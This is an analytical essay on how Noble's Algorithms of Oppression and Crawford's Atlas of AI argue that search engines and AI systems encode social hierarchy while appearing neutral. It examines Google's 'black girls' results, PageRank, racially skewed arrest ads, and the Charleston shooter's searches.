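# Social hierarchy and the appearance of neutrality in technical systems: Noble's Algorithms of Oppression and Crawford's Atlas of AI

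## The two books and what they claim

*Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), by Safiya Umoja Noble, and *Atlas of AI* (2021), by Kate Crawford, are widely read books on computing and social hierarchy, the ranking of groups in a society by money, standing or authority. Noble writes about search engines, chiefly Google's, and Crawford about the artificial intelligence (AI) industry, from the mines that supply its metals to the government offices that buy its products. Both argue that computer systems reflect existing social rankings and help keep them in place while appearing neutral.

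Noble says she is joining other critics of corporate control over information, and she lists Crawford among them. She also took part in a meeting on AI and society that Crawford helped organize with the White House and New York University. Crawford says she drew on the work of writers on the politics of technology, including Noble.

### Noble and the results page

Noble teaches at the University of California, Los Angeles, where she holds a professorship in information studies, African American studies and gender studies. She worked in multicultural marketing and advertising for twelve years, helping companies sell to Black and Latino customers and shielding the companies when those customers took offense. She then trained in library and information science. She draws on both backgrounds in the book, treating Google as an advertising company and a list of search results as a classification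 scheme, like a library catalog.

Noble's project grew out of a search for "black girls" that returned pornography, and it covers Google from 2009 to 2015. Her material is mostly dated screenshots of results pages, image searches and autocomplete suggestions. On January 25, 2013, she recorded the suggestions for "why are black women so" and, for comparison, "why are white women so". She reads a small number of these pages closely, against the history of how American media have portrayed Black women. Noble calls this a Black feminist project because she questions search results from the standpoint of a Black woman, which she argues leads her to ask things that earlier writers on Google did not. She draws on Sandra Harding, a feminist theorist of science, who held that the questions researchers fail to ask shape their picture of the world at least as much as the answers they find.

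Close reading of this kind can show that a result appeared on a certain day and what it meant to the people it described, but not how often such results appeared, because Noble took no sample. She openly presents her handful of searches as illustrations, and she warns that the book will be a historical study by the time anyone reads it.

The first two chapters deal with searches on women, girls and racial groups. Later chapters cover the searches of the man who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, the difficulty of removing damaging pages about oneself from search results, how libraries classify people, and public policy. The book closes with a Black hairdresser's struggle with the review site Yelp. Noble calls the general pattern algorithmic oppression, by which she means failures of data and ranking that harm people of color, women and other marginalized groups. She argues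 that these failures are part of how the web works rather than mere glitches, and she wants governments to regulate Google and break it up.

Noble devotes much of her effort to answering what can be called the mirror objection, the view that a system only reflects what society, the web or its users already contain. In 2013 the advertising agency Memac Ogilvy & Mather Dubai made a campaign for the United Nations to expose public sexism. It printed real Google suggestions about what women "should" or "cannot" do over women's mouths. Noble thought the campaign a useful critique, but she objected that it blamed only the people who type the queries and not the search engine. She complains that the common view of results as both objective and popular makes racist and misogynist ones look like "a simple mirror of the collective".

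### Crawford and the supply chain

Kate Crawford is an Australian scholar who holds posts at the University of Southern California and Microsoft Research, so she writes about the industry partly from inside it. In 2017 she co-founded the AI Now Institute, a center at New York University for research on the social effects of AI. *Atlas of AI* has been translated into fourteen languages, according to her website.

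*Atlas of AI* makes its argument in six chapters. "Earth" is about minerals and energy. "Labor" covers people who tag data for pennies and Amazon's warehouse staff. "Data" is about the mass collection of photographs and text, and "Classification" is about the categories into which AI developers sort people. "Affect", the psychologist's word for emotion, deals with programs that are supposed to read feelings from faces, and "State" with armies, intelligence agencies and police. A conclusion called "Power" connects these subjects.

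Crawford works largely by visiting the places she describes. She opens the chapter on minerals with a flight into San Francisco and a long drive to Silver Peak, Nevada, a settlement of about 125 people beside an underground lake of lithium brine. Pumps bring the brine up, it evaporates in green ponds, and the lithium goes into batteries for phones, laptops, cars and the backup power of data centers. Elsewhere she visits an Amazon warehouse, and uses a laptop with no network connection to read the secret documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. Cugurullo, who reviewed the book for the journal *Tecnoscienza*, describes it as a collection of stories more than of maps and analyses. That seems right, and it limits what the book can prove. A trip to a lithium mine shows vividly that computing consumes physical resources, but it does not establish how much of the lithium serves AI and how much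 serves cars. Crawford calls her account partial and concedes that it leans toward the industry's Western centers.

Crawford uses "AI" to mean a "massive industrial formation" that includes politics, labor, culture and capital, and keeps "machine learning" for the technical methods. She argues that building AI at scale takes a great deal of capital, and that those who have the capital decide what the systems are for and what they are designed to detect. The systems therefore serve "existing dominant interests", and in this sense AI is "a registry of power". A registry is an official record of who holds what, such as land or ships. The claim is about the ownership and purpose of AI systems as much as their output, so no test of a single program could fully confirm or refute it.

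Noble and Crawford disagree about remedies. Noble would like governments to regulate existing search engines and women and people of color to build alternatives. Crawford is skeptical of reforming the tools. She writes that democratizing AI to reduce inequalities of power would be a little like democratizing weapons manufacturing for the sake of peace. She would rather people asked where AI should not be used at all.

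### Earlier work

Noble and Crawford both had earlier work to build on. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), Winner argued that machines and structures can embody forms of power and authority, so people may judge them on this as well as on their efficiency. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted software bias by its source. Preexisting bias comes from society or the designers, technical bias from the limits of the machinery or method, and emergent bias from use in circumstances the designers did not foresee.

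Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), studied classifications ranging from lists of diseases to the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. They argued that people stop noticing a classification once it becomes routine, though it continues to shape lives. Lucas Introna and Nissenbaum, in *Shaping the Web* (2000), argued that search engines favor popular and powerful sites over the rest. Noble builds directly on their critique of search engines, but she complains that critics of Google had focused on the company's commercial self-interest and said too little about race and gender together.

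### How a computer ranks and classifies

A search engine ranks pages by giving each one a score, computed from signals such as how many other pages link to it, and listing them from highest to lowest. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, described links as votes and took the idea from academic citation, where a paper that many others cite probably matters. Noble points out that a scholarly paper goes through peer review before anyone can cite it, while nobody checks a web page before others link to it.

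Suppose a grocer wants to use machine learning to recognize fruit in photographs. The grocer first chooses a taxonomy, an ordered scheme of categories such as apple, pear and plum. Someone then gathers several thousand pictures and gives each a label, the name of its category. The labeled pictures are the training set. A computer goes through them many times, adjusting the numbers in a mathematical model until the model's answers mostly match the labels. The result is a classifier, a program that assigns a new picture to one of the categories.

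A classifier trained to sort pictures of fruit into apples and pears will label a quince as one or the other, because it has no other categories. If the labelers mistook green apples for pears, the classifier will tend to repeat the mistake and still score well on any test that uses the same labels. This hardly matters with fruit, but when the pictures show people and the categories are races, characters or emotions, someone still has to choose the categories, examples and labels, and each choice can introduce a social ranking.

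### Three claims

The argument that Noble and Crawford share comes apart into three claims:

- The encoding claim is that a system's data, categories, ranking rules or ownership carry an existing social ranking.
- The maintenance claim is that the system's outputs or operation help to keep that ranking in place.
- The appearance claim is that the system looks neutral, and that this shields it from challenge.

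Noble makes all three claims in her introduction, where she writes that discrimination is "embedded in computer code", that digital decisions "reinforce oppressive social relationships", and that people suffer oppression with the help of "allegedly neutral technologies". Crawford makes them on the first two pages of her conclusion. She writes that AI systems encode narrow classifications, that in courts, hospitals and schools they "can reproduce, optimize, and amplify existing structural inequalities", and that, according to the standard account, they must be more objective than the people who made them. She states the encoding claim as fact but the maintenance claim, in that sentence, as a possibility. She was blunter about the appearance of neutrality in an interview with MIT Technology Review (2021), where she said that the usual writing on AI had left people with a skewed picture of technical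 systems as "somehow objective and neutral".

Any of the claims can be true without the others, though they sound like steps in one story. For example, a town might have two neighborhoods, Hill and River, where Hill families have had the better jobs for generations. The town's college uses a computer program to help award scholarships.

Suppose the program scores applicants and adds points for each relative who attended the college. Most of those relatives come from Hill, so the score encodes the old ranking. But the college prints a warning about this on every form, and the committee now ignores the scores and chooses applicants at random. In this case the encoding claim is true, but the maintenance and appearance claims are false.

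Now let the computer make a random draw in which every applicant has one entry. Nothing in the data or the rule favors Hill. The college, however, pays out only at the end of the year, and River families who win cannot find the fees in the meantime, so they turn the money down. The scheme helps to keep Hill ahead, and River residents say so at every town meeting. Only the maintenance claim is true. (Someone who counts the payment date as part of the system would say that the encoding claim is true as well. Crawford, who draws the boundary around a whole industry, would probably count it.)

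In the final case, the college pays in advance. River children enroll in fair numbers and the old gap starts to close. The townspeople hear that a computer picks the names, assume it must be impartial, and never ask to see how it works. Only the appearance claim is now true, and the townspeople happen to be right that the computer is impartial.

The claims therefore need different evidence. To test the claim about encoding, a researcher can inspect the system's data, categories, rules and owners. Maintenance is a claim about effects, so the researcher has to compare what happens with the system to what would have happened without it. For appearance, the researcher has to find out what people believe about computers and whether that belief stops them from objecting. A screenshot of an offensive results page is decent evidence of encoding, but by itself it is weak evidence of maintenance and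 almost no evidence of what the public thinks of Google.

A company that raises the mirror objection, defending its search engine as a reflection of the web, concedes most of the encoding claim but does not answer the maintenance claim. Results that accurately reflect an old prejudice might still keep it going when they appear at the top of a page that millions of people consult, but whether they do has to be measured.

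### Three senses of "neutral"

People who argue over whether a computer system is neutral often mean different things by the word. Procedural neutrality means applying the same rule to everyone, whatever the results. The college's points for relatives meet this standard, since any applicant with a relative on the rolls gets them. Outcome neutrality requires that the results not favor one group over another by some stated measure, and the points do not meet that requirement. Neutrality of intention depends on what the makers wanted. The administrator who added the points may have meant to reward loyalty to the college without ever thinking about Hill or River.

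The words "by some stated measure" matter because the same outcome can be neutral by one measure and lopsided by another. Suppose 200 children from Hill and 100 from River apply for 30 scholarships, and 20 go to Hill and 10 to River. Every applicant had the same one-in-ten chance. But if the neighborhoods have equal numbers of children, a Hill child was twice as likely as a River child to get a scholarship. The town cannot use arithmetic to decide whether it should care about neutrality among applicants or among residents.

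Noble argues that search looks neutral because people judge a mathematical method by its mechanical steps, such as tracing the links among pages. If those steps treat every page alike, people call the result objective. Her complaint about race and gender is mainly about outcomes, so pointing out that the same formula ranks every page does not answer it. She separately criticizes the procedure itself, charging that Google favored its own services and its advertisers.

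Noble leaves the question of intention open, writing of "either willful neglect or a profit imperative". She cites a 2017 memo in which James Damore, a Google engineer, argued against the company's diversity efforts, as a sign that some of the people who build search tools hold sexist views. The memo is evidence about attitudes at Google, but it doesn't show how those attitudes would have got into the ranking. Crawford goes further, writing that AI systems are "designed to discriminate" and that their effect on inequality "is no accident". She means more than the harmless technical sense of "discriminate" (telling one thing from another, as a fruit classifier does), because she says in the same sentence that the systems are designed to amplify hierarchies. To prove such a purpose, she would need internal documents, testimony or a record of decisions, because biased outputs can result from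 malice, indifference or honest error.

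## Google's results for "black girls"

On September 18, 2011, Noble searched Google for "black girls", without adding "porn" or "sex", and saved the first page of results. By her count, half of the ten links were sexual. She later described the page for a general audience in The Root's *Google Equates Black Girls With Sex; Why?*. The first result was a pornographic site, and more pornography followed. Another result was for a rock band of white British men who called themselves Black Girls. Only one link led to an organization that tries to encourage girls, the nonprofit Black Girls Rock!. The advertisements on the right were also sexually explicit.

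### How she chose her searches

In 2009 a friend, André Brock of the University of Michigan, told Noble she should see what happened when she Googled "black girls." She searched for the phrase again when she wanted something to entertain her stepdaughter and the girl's cousins. (The introduction to her book puts a search of this kind in the fall of 2010 and the first chapter puts it in the spring of 2011, so the dated screenshot is better evidence than the anecdote.) Noble had expected the Black feminist reading in her search history to change the results, but it did not.

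Noble went on to search for other racial and gender identities, sometimes on a hunch. In *What Search Engines Say About Women* (2012), an article for the feminist magazine *Bitch*, she describes searching for "women's magazines" because she suspected feminist titles would rank low. She gave up on the eleventh page without finding *Bitch*.

Noble roughly checked the main result with her students. She used to ask them to imagine a girl of eight or sixteen looking for herself and her friends online, and a volunteer would type in "black girls". When pornography came up first, the students assumed they had done something wrong. They put quotation marks around the phrase and made sure nobody was signed in to Gmail, in case someone's past searches for pornography were affecting the results. Pornography still came first, though the top site changed from year to year. Noble warned readers that their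 results might differ with their location, their search history and whether they had turned on a filter for adult content, and she wondered whether teaching in the Midwest made a difference. The result therefore recurred over several years, at least where she taught, but nobody measured how common it was elsewhere.

Noble also saved other kinds of results, including the first page of image results for "black girls" on April 3, 2014. The cover of her book shows nine of Google's suggested endings for "why are black women so": angry, loud, mean, attractive, lazy, annoying, confident, sassy and insecure. These suggestions come largely from what other people have typed, while the ten links come from web pages and the advertisements come from companies that pay for them. An offensive suggestion is therefore evidence of what users ask and of Google's decision to repeat it, but little evidence of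 how Google ranks pages.

### How links become a ranking

Sergey Brin and Larry Page built Google around a formula called PageRank, which they developed as graduate students at Stanford. It gives each page p a score:

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × the sum of PR(q)/L(q) over all pages q that link to p

N is the total number of pages, L(q) is the number of links on page q, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. Brin and Page explained the score by imagining a person who surfs the web at random. The surfer follows a link on the current page with probability d and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there in the long run. A link from a high-scoring page raises a page's score more than a link from an obscure one, and a page that links to many others splits its influence among them.

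In an example web of six pages, a pornographic site, A, and its partner, B, link to each other. The owner has made two more pages only to link to A. A girls' club and a library also link to each other. Each page links to only one other, so L(q) is always 1. Because there are six pages, the first term of the formula is 0.15/6, or 0.025.

Nobody links to the two extra pages, so each scores 0.025. The club and the library have equal scores, because each depends only on the other. If that score is x, then x = 0.025 + 0.85x, so x = 0.167. For the other pair, A = 0.025 + 0.85 × (B + 0.025 + 0.025) and B = 0.025 + 0.85 × A. Solving these equations gives A = 0.320 and B = 0.297.

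| Page | Pages that link to it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A (pornographic site) | B and the two extra pages | 0.320 |
| B (its partner) | A | 0.297 |
| Girls' club | Library | 0.167 |
| Library | Girls' club | 0.167 |
| Each extra page | None | 0.025 |

The pornographic site scores nearly twice as high as the club. Without the two extra pages, which took the site's owner an afternoon to make, the four remaining pages would tie at 0.25. If the club's supporters add two pages too, the club and A tie again, at 0.240 each. Nothing in the formula refers to race or sex. The formula is procedurally neutral because it applies the same rule to every page, but it gives an advantage to whoever has the time, money or skill to arrange links.

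Arranging links is one part of search engine optimization, the business of changing a site and the links to it so that it ranks higher. Noble puts the industry's size in the billions of dollars. She also saw a similar case among women's magazines. *Cosmopolitan* and *Woman's Day*, which she says belonged to the Hearst Corporation, were among those that ranked well, and she pointed out that a company with several titles can raise all their rankings by having them link to one another.

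A site can also rank for words its own text doesn't contain if enough other pages use those words when they link to it. By 2005 pranksters had linked the words "miserable failure" to a page about President George W. Bush so often that the page came up in searches for the phrase. Noble discusses this trick, called Google bombing.

The six-page example leaves out much of how Google ranks pages. Google tries to detect links that people create only to raise a score, and by 2013 it said publicly that it sorted pages by more than 200 factors. Basic PageRank also gives a page the same score whatever the user types, so the engine has to find the pages that match the query before it can order them. Noble often writes "PageRank" when she means the whole list of results, which makes the formula sound more responsible for the results than it was. A likelier explanation for the 2011 results is that pornographic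 sites used "black girls" in titles and links to label their product, while fewer well-linked pages about actual girls used the phrase. But Google has never published the calculation behind that results page, so this remains a guess.

Google also had an adult filter that hid explicit pages from anyone who switched it on, so the company's software could recognize many such pages. In 2010 Google introduced Google Instant, which showed results while the user was still typing. Noble cites the blogger Veronica Arreola, who noticed that Instant at first left out the words "Latinas", "lesbian" and "bisexual" because their first pages of results were X-rated. Anyone who typed one of these words and pressed Enter still got those results, and Arreola reasonably asked why a company as capable as Google couldn't move the pornography to the second page.

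### Whether advertisers shape the unpaid results

Noble's account of advertising is the weakest part of her explanation. Advertisers who used AdWords, Google's advertising program at the time, bid on keywords and paid only when someone clicked. Noble writes that this mechanism "works in tandem with PageRank", and that results which don't look like advertising are "influenced by the advertising algorithm". But in her earlier article for The Root, she wrote that the program that placed ads was different from the one that generated search results.

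Google's account fits the earlier article better. The company tells website owners that it takes no payment to rank a site higher. It has an interest in saying so, but Noble offers little evidence to contradict it. She quotes Google's founders, Brin and Page, who wrote as students that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". That prediction about the industry doesn't show what Google later did. She also relies on a 2010 report by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, which accused Google of moving its own services, and sites that bought advertising, to the top.

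The charge that Google favors its own services has held up well. In 2017 the European Commission fined the company €2.42 billion for giving its shopping service better placement than rival services, and the European Union's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. But this favoritism can't explain the results page that Noble saved, because Google did not own the pornographic sites on it.

Money could also have influenced the unpaid results indirectly. The explicit ads show that companies would pay to reach people who searched for "black girls". Such a company also has good reason to hire a search engine optimizer to raise its site in the unpaid results, without paying Google anything. Noble makes this argument as well, and it does not require any secret connection between Google's advertising and search programs.

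The US government's antitrust case against Google produced better evidence on how results are ranked. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president for search, testified in 2023 that a system called Navboost uses records of what people clicked over the previous thirteen months. His testimony supports a claim Noble quoted from a trade writer in 2018, that a click, or the lack of one, affects later results. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and he treated its huge supply of user data as one of its advantages over rivals.

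A search engine that learns from clicks can satisfy most searchers and still badly serve the people whom the query describes, a problem that has little to do with advertisers. Suppose 100 people search for "black girls" and 80 of them want pornography. The engine will learn to put pornography first, though the other 20 may include the only girls in the group. An adult who wants pornography could easily add a word to the query, whereas a girl looking for something about herself has to guess which words will keep the pornography away.

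Noble asks how people in a minority could ever control the way a search engine represents them if the majority rules. Even if all Black girls searched, there would be too few of them to outvote everyone else. People mostly click on links near the top, so a high-ranking site gets clicks partly because of its position, and those clicks can help keep it there. A designer can correct for this but has to do it deliberately.

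### Ads for arrest records

When Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, searched for her own name, she saw an ad that read "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" and offered a background check from a company called Instant Checkmate. The company had no arrest record for her. It did have arrest records under the name Kristen Sparrow, but a search for that name brought up no Instant Checkmate ad.

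Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, audited the ads that appeared when she searched for people's names. She took 63 first names, nearly all from earlier studies of names given mostly to Black or mostly to white babies, and collected 2,184 full names of real people online who had those first names. She searched for each full name on google.com and on the website of the news agency Reuters, which carried ads supplied by Google, and recorded whether the ads contained the word "arrest" or similar language.

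On the Reuters site, black-identifying names were 25 percent more likely, in relative terms, than white-identifying names to get an ad suggesting an arrest. Totaled by group, Sweeney's table shows that 291 of the 488 Instant Checkmate ads for black-identifying names (60 percent) mentioned arrest, compared with 308 of the 638 for white-identifying names (48 percent). Sweeney calculated that chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times. Rates varied widely between individual names. Arrest was mentioned in 86 percent of the ads for DeShawn and 23 percent of those for Jill, but also in 81 percent of those for Dustin, a name given mostly to white babies.

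On google.com, there was a larger difference in whose names drew the ads. Only 835 of the 2,184 people had black-identifying names, but those names drew 366 of the 432 Instant Checkmate ads. Nearly all the Instant Checkmate ads on the site used arrest language, whichever group the name belonged to.

Nobody has fully explained the pattern. Instant Checkmate told Sweeney that it had given Google the same ad text for groups of last names, without regard to first names. In response to press coverage, Google said that its advertising system "does not conduct any racial profiling" and that advertisers choose their own keywords. Both statements could be true. If an advertiser supplies several versions of an ad, the system could learn to favor the one people click most. It would then show "Arrested?" more often beside Black names if users clicked it more often there. Sweeney recorded ads but not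 clicks, so her data can't show whether this happened.

Sweeney's study is better evidence of a systematic difference between racial groups than Noble's screenshots are, though it covers only ads, not unpaid results. It also comes closer to showing a concrete harm, since an employer who looks up two applicants might see an arrest ad beside only one of them. Sweeney cites an earlier experiment in which résumés with white-identifying names got 50 percent more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with black-identifying names. She did not test whether the ads changed anyone's decision, so her study supports the encoding claim but leaves the maintenance claim plausible but unproved.

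### What changed after 2012

Google's results for "black girls" improved soon after Noble's article appeared in the spring of 2012. On April 15, she added a note to *Missed Connections* (2012), her web page about the article, saying that Google had recently changed its algorithm and that pornography was no longer the main result. She ended the note with "Thanks, Google." In her book, she says only that the change had happened by August 2012.

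It is unclear why the results changed. The Markup's *Can Big Tech Fix Its Racist Algorithms?* (2020) observed that the pornographic sites "quietly vanished" soon after the article came out, which suggests that someone at Google had read it, but Google made no official statement. The book mentions Panda, a Google update aimed at low-quality sites, in connection with the change. Google first released Panda in February 2011, seven months before Noble's screenshot, so if Panda was responsible, it must have been a later version. Public attention had also begun to help. Noble reported that Black Girls Rock! ranked high when her class tried the search that semester, while the group was promoting a television special.

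The results improved only partly. In early 2013 the first link went to a site called Black Girls Are Easy, which Noble told readers of The Root relied on stereotypes of Black women but was not pornography. She still found sexualized results for Asian and Latina girls. She also told an interviewer at the University of Illinois that the ads on the "black girls" page were still pornographic (Chamberlain, *Do Google search results reflect racial bias?*).

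By the time the book came out in 2018, its best-known example was years out of date, which led to a public quarrel. Noble had posted a link on Twitter to the book's Amazon page, where a blurb invited people to search for "black girls" and said that "Big Booty" and other sexually explicit terms were likely to come up. Alexander Magoun, a historian at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), ran the search, and the first link was to Black Girls Code, which teaches programming. Further down, he found a dance compilation, a video of two girls fighting, two news articles and Black Girls Rock!. A search for "white girls" brought up the 2016 film *White Girl*.

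Magoun said on his institute's account that the searches "don't quite match" Noble's thesis, though he added that one set of image results was "arguably far worse". Noble answered that search results change, that she had written the book over several years, and that it did not depend on comparing two searches. She asked whether he had read the book, which he had not. After many angry replies, he apologized, and Noble accepted.

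Gizmodo (2018) sided with Noble, calling the check "cursory Googling" that dismissed an expert's work on the basis of marketing copy. The institute then deleted the whole exchange, including the apology, and said nobody had authorized any of the tweets. Noble told Gizmodo that the deletion made it look "as if there was never an aggression in the first place", and that the affair showed how people dismiss research by women of color.

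The columnist Ferguson, in *In Search of Black and White*, thought Magoun had done nothing worse than use the wrong account, because the blurb made a claim that anyone could check and he had checked it. Ferguson is right that the blurb, written in the present tense, was no longer true. But a search in 2018 can't refute a screenshot from 2011. Both Magoun and the blurb's writer should have read the book, which concedes that searches for "black girls" no longer returned nearly as many pornographic results.

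### The keyword test of 2020

In July 2020 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology companies, found that Google's Keyword Planner, which suggests search terms to advertisers, still associated Black girls with pornography. Its reporters Leon Yin and Aaron Sankin entered "Black girls" and got 435 suggestions. Google's own filter flagged 203 of them (47 percent) as "adult ideas". The filter missed obvious sexual phrases and the name of a pornography company, so many of the remaining 232 would also have led to pornography.

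The reporters also found mostly pornographic suggestions for Latina and Asian girls, and for boys of the same groups. The tool returned no suggestions for "White girls" or "White boys". Google did not explain why, though advertisers would have seen the same thing whatever the reason. Someone may have blocked those phrases earlier, in which case the comparison shows unequal protection but doesn't measure how often people search for pornography with white performers.

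A Google spokesperson, Suzanne Blackburn, called the language offensive and said a filter had not worked as intended. After The Markup asked about it, Google appeared to block every combination of a race or ethnicity with "boys" or "girls". This removed the pornography, but it also left a business that wanted to sell dolls or school supplies to Black families with no suggestions. Google had made the same sort of repair to Instant ten years earlier.

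Since 2024 Google has put an AI-written summary above the links for many searches. A language model writes it using pages that the search system retrieves, so a poor choice of pages can affect the summary too. Readers may never look at the links below and may not notice what the summary leaves out. To learn whether summaries in 2026 still treat groups differently, researchers would have to do what Sweeney did with names, running matched queries about many groups, in different places and on different days, and counting the results. Her percentages and The Markup's come from older products, so applying them to the summaries would be a mistake.

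### The mirror objection to Noble's case

LaToya Shambo, who runs the marketing firm Black Girl Digital, told The Markup that Google was reflecting what was on the internet. In her view, pornography companies had done a better job of making content that Google could connect with "black girls". She argued that too few people were publishing editorial material for Google to find and display. She wanted Black-owned businesses to publish more and choose their keywords well, but she also thought Google should change its tool.

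Google's spokesperson partly agreed with her. Blackburn said that because Google's products constantly take in data from the web, biases in the wider culture can become part of its algorithms. She described this as a harm that a permanent team at the company was working to reduce.

Noble replied that the material existed and the search engines weren't finding it. She told The Markup that there were "all kinds of different online Black communities", and that search results didn't reflect how those communities represented themselves. In the earlier interview with Chamberlain, she had granted that search engines retrieve popular sites, but pointed out that they also retrieve sites that someone has spent money and skill optimizing. In Time, she recalled asking, "If Google isn't responsible for its algorithm, then who is?"

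To settle the disagreement about supply, someone would have had to count the relevant web pages in 2011 and check where each ranked. As far as the published evidence shows, nobody did. Shambo may well be right that pornographers had produced far more pages, but a first page holds only ten links, and it wouldn't take many good pages to fill it. Black Girls Rock! was already on the list in 2011, and it rose the next year when a television campaign brought it visitors.

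The lack of suggestions for "White girls" is harder to explain as a reflection of the web. Plenty of pages use the phrase, both pornographic and not, so a tool that only reflected the web would have suggested something. The sexual material came from the web, but Google's system, whether by a deliberate block or by accident, kept it out of the suggestions only for white children's search terms.

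## Hate sites in search results and the Charleston killings

In March 2004 the first result of a Google search for "Jew" was Jew Watch, a site on which a Missouri man, Frank Weltner, alleged many Jewish conspiracies. Steven Weinstock, a New York real estate investor, started a petition asking Google to remove it. *Google flap shows Web challenge*, an article by the Jewish news agency JTA, reported that he had more than 118,000 replies by late April. Google's spokesman, David Krane, answered that petitions had no effect on its ranking technology. The fact-checking site Snopes quoted Google as saying that the objectivity of its ranking function prevented it from making changes.

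Google posted an explanation with the results instead. The company wrote that a site's rank "relies heavily on computer algorithms using thousands of factors", and that subtleties of language sometimes cause unpredictable anomalies. It added that the word "Jew" often appears in antisemitic writing, while Jewish organizations tend to write "Jewish", so searches for "Judaism" or "Jewish people" gave better results. The linguist Geoffrey Nunberg gave much the same reason in *"Jew" in Wikipedia* (2012). Google also considers how prominently a page uses a term, for example in its headings, and few other sites used the singular "Jew" so prominently. This is a plausible account of how the site reached the top, but it doesn't explain why Google should have left it there.

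The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which monitors antisemitism, declared itself "extremely pleased" that Google had heard its concerns. Noble complains that the ADL accepted the excuse that a computer had produced the ranking. This is a little harsh, since the statement she quotes treated the notice as a stopgap until Google made technical changes, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had written to the ADL promising to re-examine how the company classified sites. But in 2012 she still found antisemitic pages mixed in with informative ones, and a link to the disclaimer at the bottom. (Her text dates Google's statement to 2011. JTA's report puts the episode in 2004, which fits her own remark that eight years had passed.)

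Noble's better argument is that Google already removed such pages where the law required it. In October 2002 the Harvard researchers Zittrain and Edelman checked several thousand sites they thought likely to be controversial. *Localized Google search result exclusions* reports that Google's French version left out 113 of them wholly or in part, and that the German version left out 65 of those 113. Many of the excluded sites carried neo-Nazi or white supremacist material. Noble also finds the removals troubling, because Google presented the shortened lists as if they were complete. In April 2004 the blogger dw reported in *Joogle, Part 2* that Seth Finkelstein, who had investigated the case, had found Jew Watch itself missing from the French and German versions.

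Google could remove the page but chose not to in the United States. Krane more or less said this when he told the Jewish Journal that the company would make no changes unless a page broke local law. A company can defend that policy on free speech grounds, but people at Google chose it, so "objectivity" doesn't describe it well.

The ranking changed within weeks anyway. Daniel Sieradski, who edited the blog Jewschool, persuaded many sites to link to Wikipedia's article on the word, and the article rose to first place. Jew Watch's web host shut the site down for nearly a week, which also lowered its rank. Neo-Nazi sites then began their own link campaign against Jewschool. Public opinion about Jews is unlikely to have reversed in a month, which suggests that the original result did not mirror it.

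### Dylann Roof's search

On June 17, 2015, Dylann Roof, who was 21, joined a Bible-study group at Emanuel African Methodist Episcopal Church in Charleston, South Carolina. He sat with its members, all of them Black, for about 45 minutes and then shot and killed nine people. A few hours earlier he had posted a manifesto on his own website.

Roof wrote that the Trayvon Martin case had "truly awakened" him. In 2012 George Zimmerman, a neighborhood watch volunteer, shot and killed Martin, an unarmed Black 17-year-old. Roof read the Wikipedia article about the shooting and decided Zimmerman was in the right. He then typed "black on White crime" into Google and, he wrote, "I have never been the same since that day." The first website he came to belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group, and had page after page about Black people murdering white people. He asked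 how the news could make so much of Martin's death while ignoring hundreds of these killings.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit recounted in *United States of America v. Dylann Storm Roof* (2021) that Roof expressed the same belief in his confession to FBI agents, justifying the killings by claiming that Black people murdered white people daily. In his manifesto, he also called such crime a crisis that the media ignored.

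When Noble searched for "black on white crimes" herself, Google led her to conservative and white supremacist sites that gave a skewed picture of crime. NPR's *What Happened When Dylann Roof Asked Google For Information About Race?* (2017) describes similar results that reporters got a year or so later. The first result was a post from the conservative Daily Wire, and the second was New Nation News, a site that promotes racial segregation. The top five also included American Renaissance, a magazine that publishes pseudo-scientific claims of Black inferiority. A forum on the neo-Nazi site The Daily Stormer appeared further down the page. The Council of Conservative Citizens did not appear.

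In an essay published before her book, Noble (2017) pointed out that Roof's search had failed to give him sources such as FBI crime statistics or work by scholars of race. In the FBI's figures for 2013, white offenders killed 2,509 of the 3,005 white victims (83 percent) in murders with one victim and one known offender. Noble concluded that Google had instead delivered lies that "bolstered his already racist outlook and violent antiblack tendencies". The word "already" makes this a claim that the lies reinforced views Roof held before his search. But she also offered the Charleston killings as a case in which misinformation had been deadly, which is a much stronger claim. A reviewer of the book, in Pacific Standard's *Dylann Roof's Fateful Google Search*, thought she did not necessarily assume that better results would have prevented the massacre, and added that Roof might have scrolled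 for pages to find what he wanted.

### Data voids

Noble told an interviewer that the phrase Roof typed tends to appear on white supremacist and neo-Nazi sites (Colorlines' *How Google Search Can Serve Up Racist Results*). Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft and danah boyd, founder of the research institute Data & Society, describe this kind of problem in *Data Voids* (2019). A data void occurs when there is little relevant material for a search term, or little good material. A small group can fill the gap with its own pages because nobody else is competing for the term.

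Suppose the web has 1,000 sound pages about race and crime, written by statisticians, reporters and professors. Hardly any use the phrase "black on white crime", because most of their writers do not think of crime that way. Another 12 pages do use it, and white supremacists wrote ten of them. If a user searches for the phrase, an engine that looks for those words will find the 12 pages first. Even if it ranks those 12 fairly, the user will still get a page of propaganda. To do better, the engine has to match the search to the 1,000 pages that answer the same question in different words.

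Reputable publishers rarely used the phrase, but it was apparently not rare in searches. When NPR's reporters typed "black on", Google's first suggestion was "black on white crime". A user who typed only those two words could reach the propaganda by accepting the suggestion.

All sorts of people use the words "black girls", but someone who types "black on white crime" has picked up a phrase that racist groups promote, perhaps without knowing where it came from. The objection that search engines only mirror the web is therefore partly right here. Google's spokesperson told NPR that search reflects the information available on the internet, and that may have been true for this exact phrase. The designers of a search engine still choose whether it should match a loaded phrase so literally.

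### Whether the ranking changed Roof's mind

Nobody can recover the page that Roof saw. Court documents suggest only that he searched around 2013, and the psychologist Robert Epstein told NPR that no public archive keeps old search rankings. Roof called the council's site the first one he "came to", but Google may not have listed it first. He could also have found it in other ways, since its coverage of Martin's death drew more than 170,000 visitors in a single day, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks hate groups (SPLC (2015)). The center also thought that Roof might have been a regular commenter on The Daily Stormer, so his views probably did not come from one search alone.

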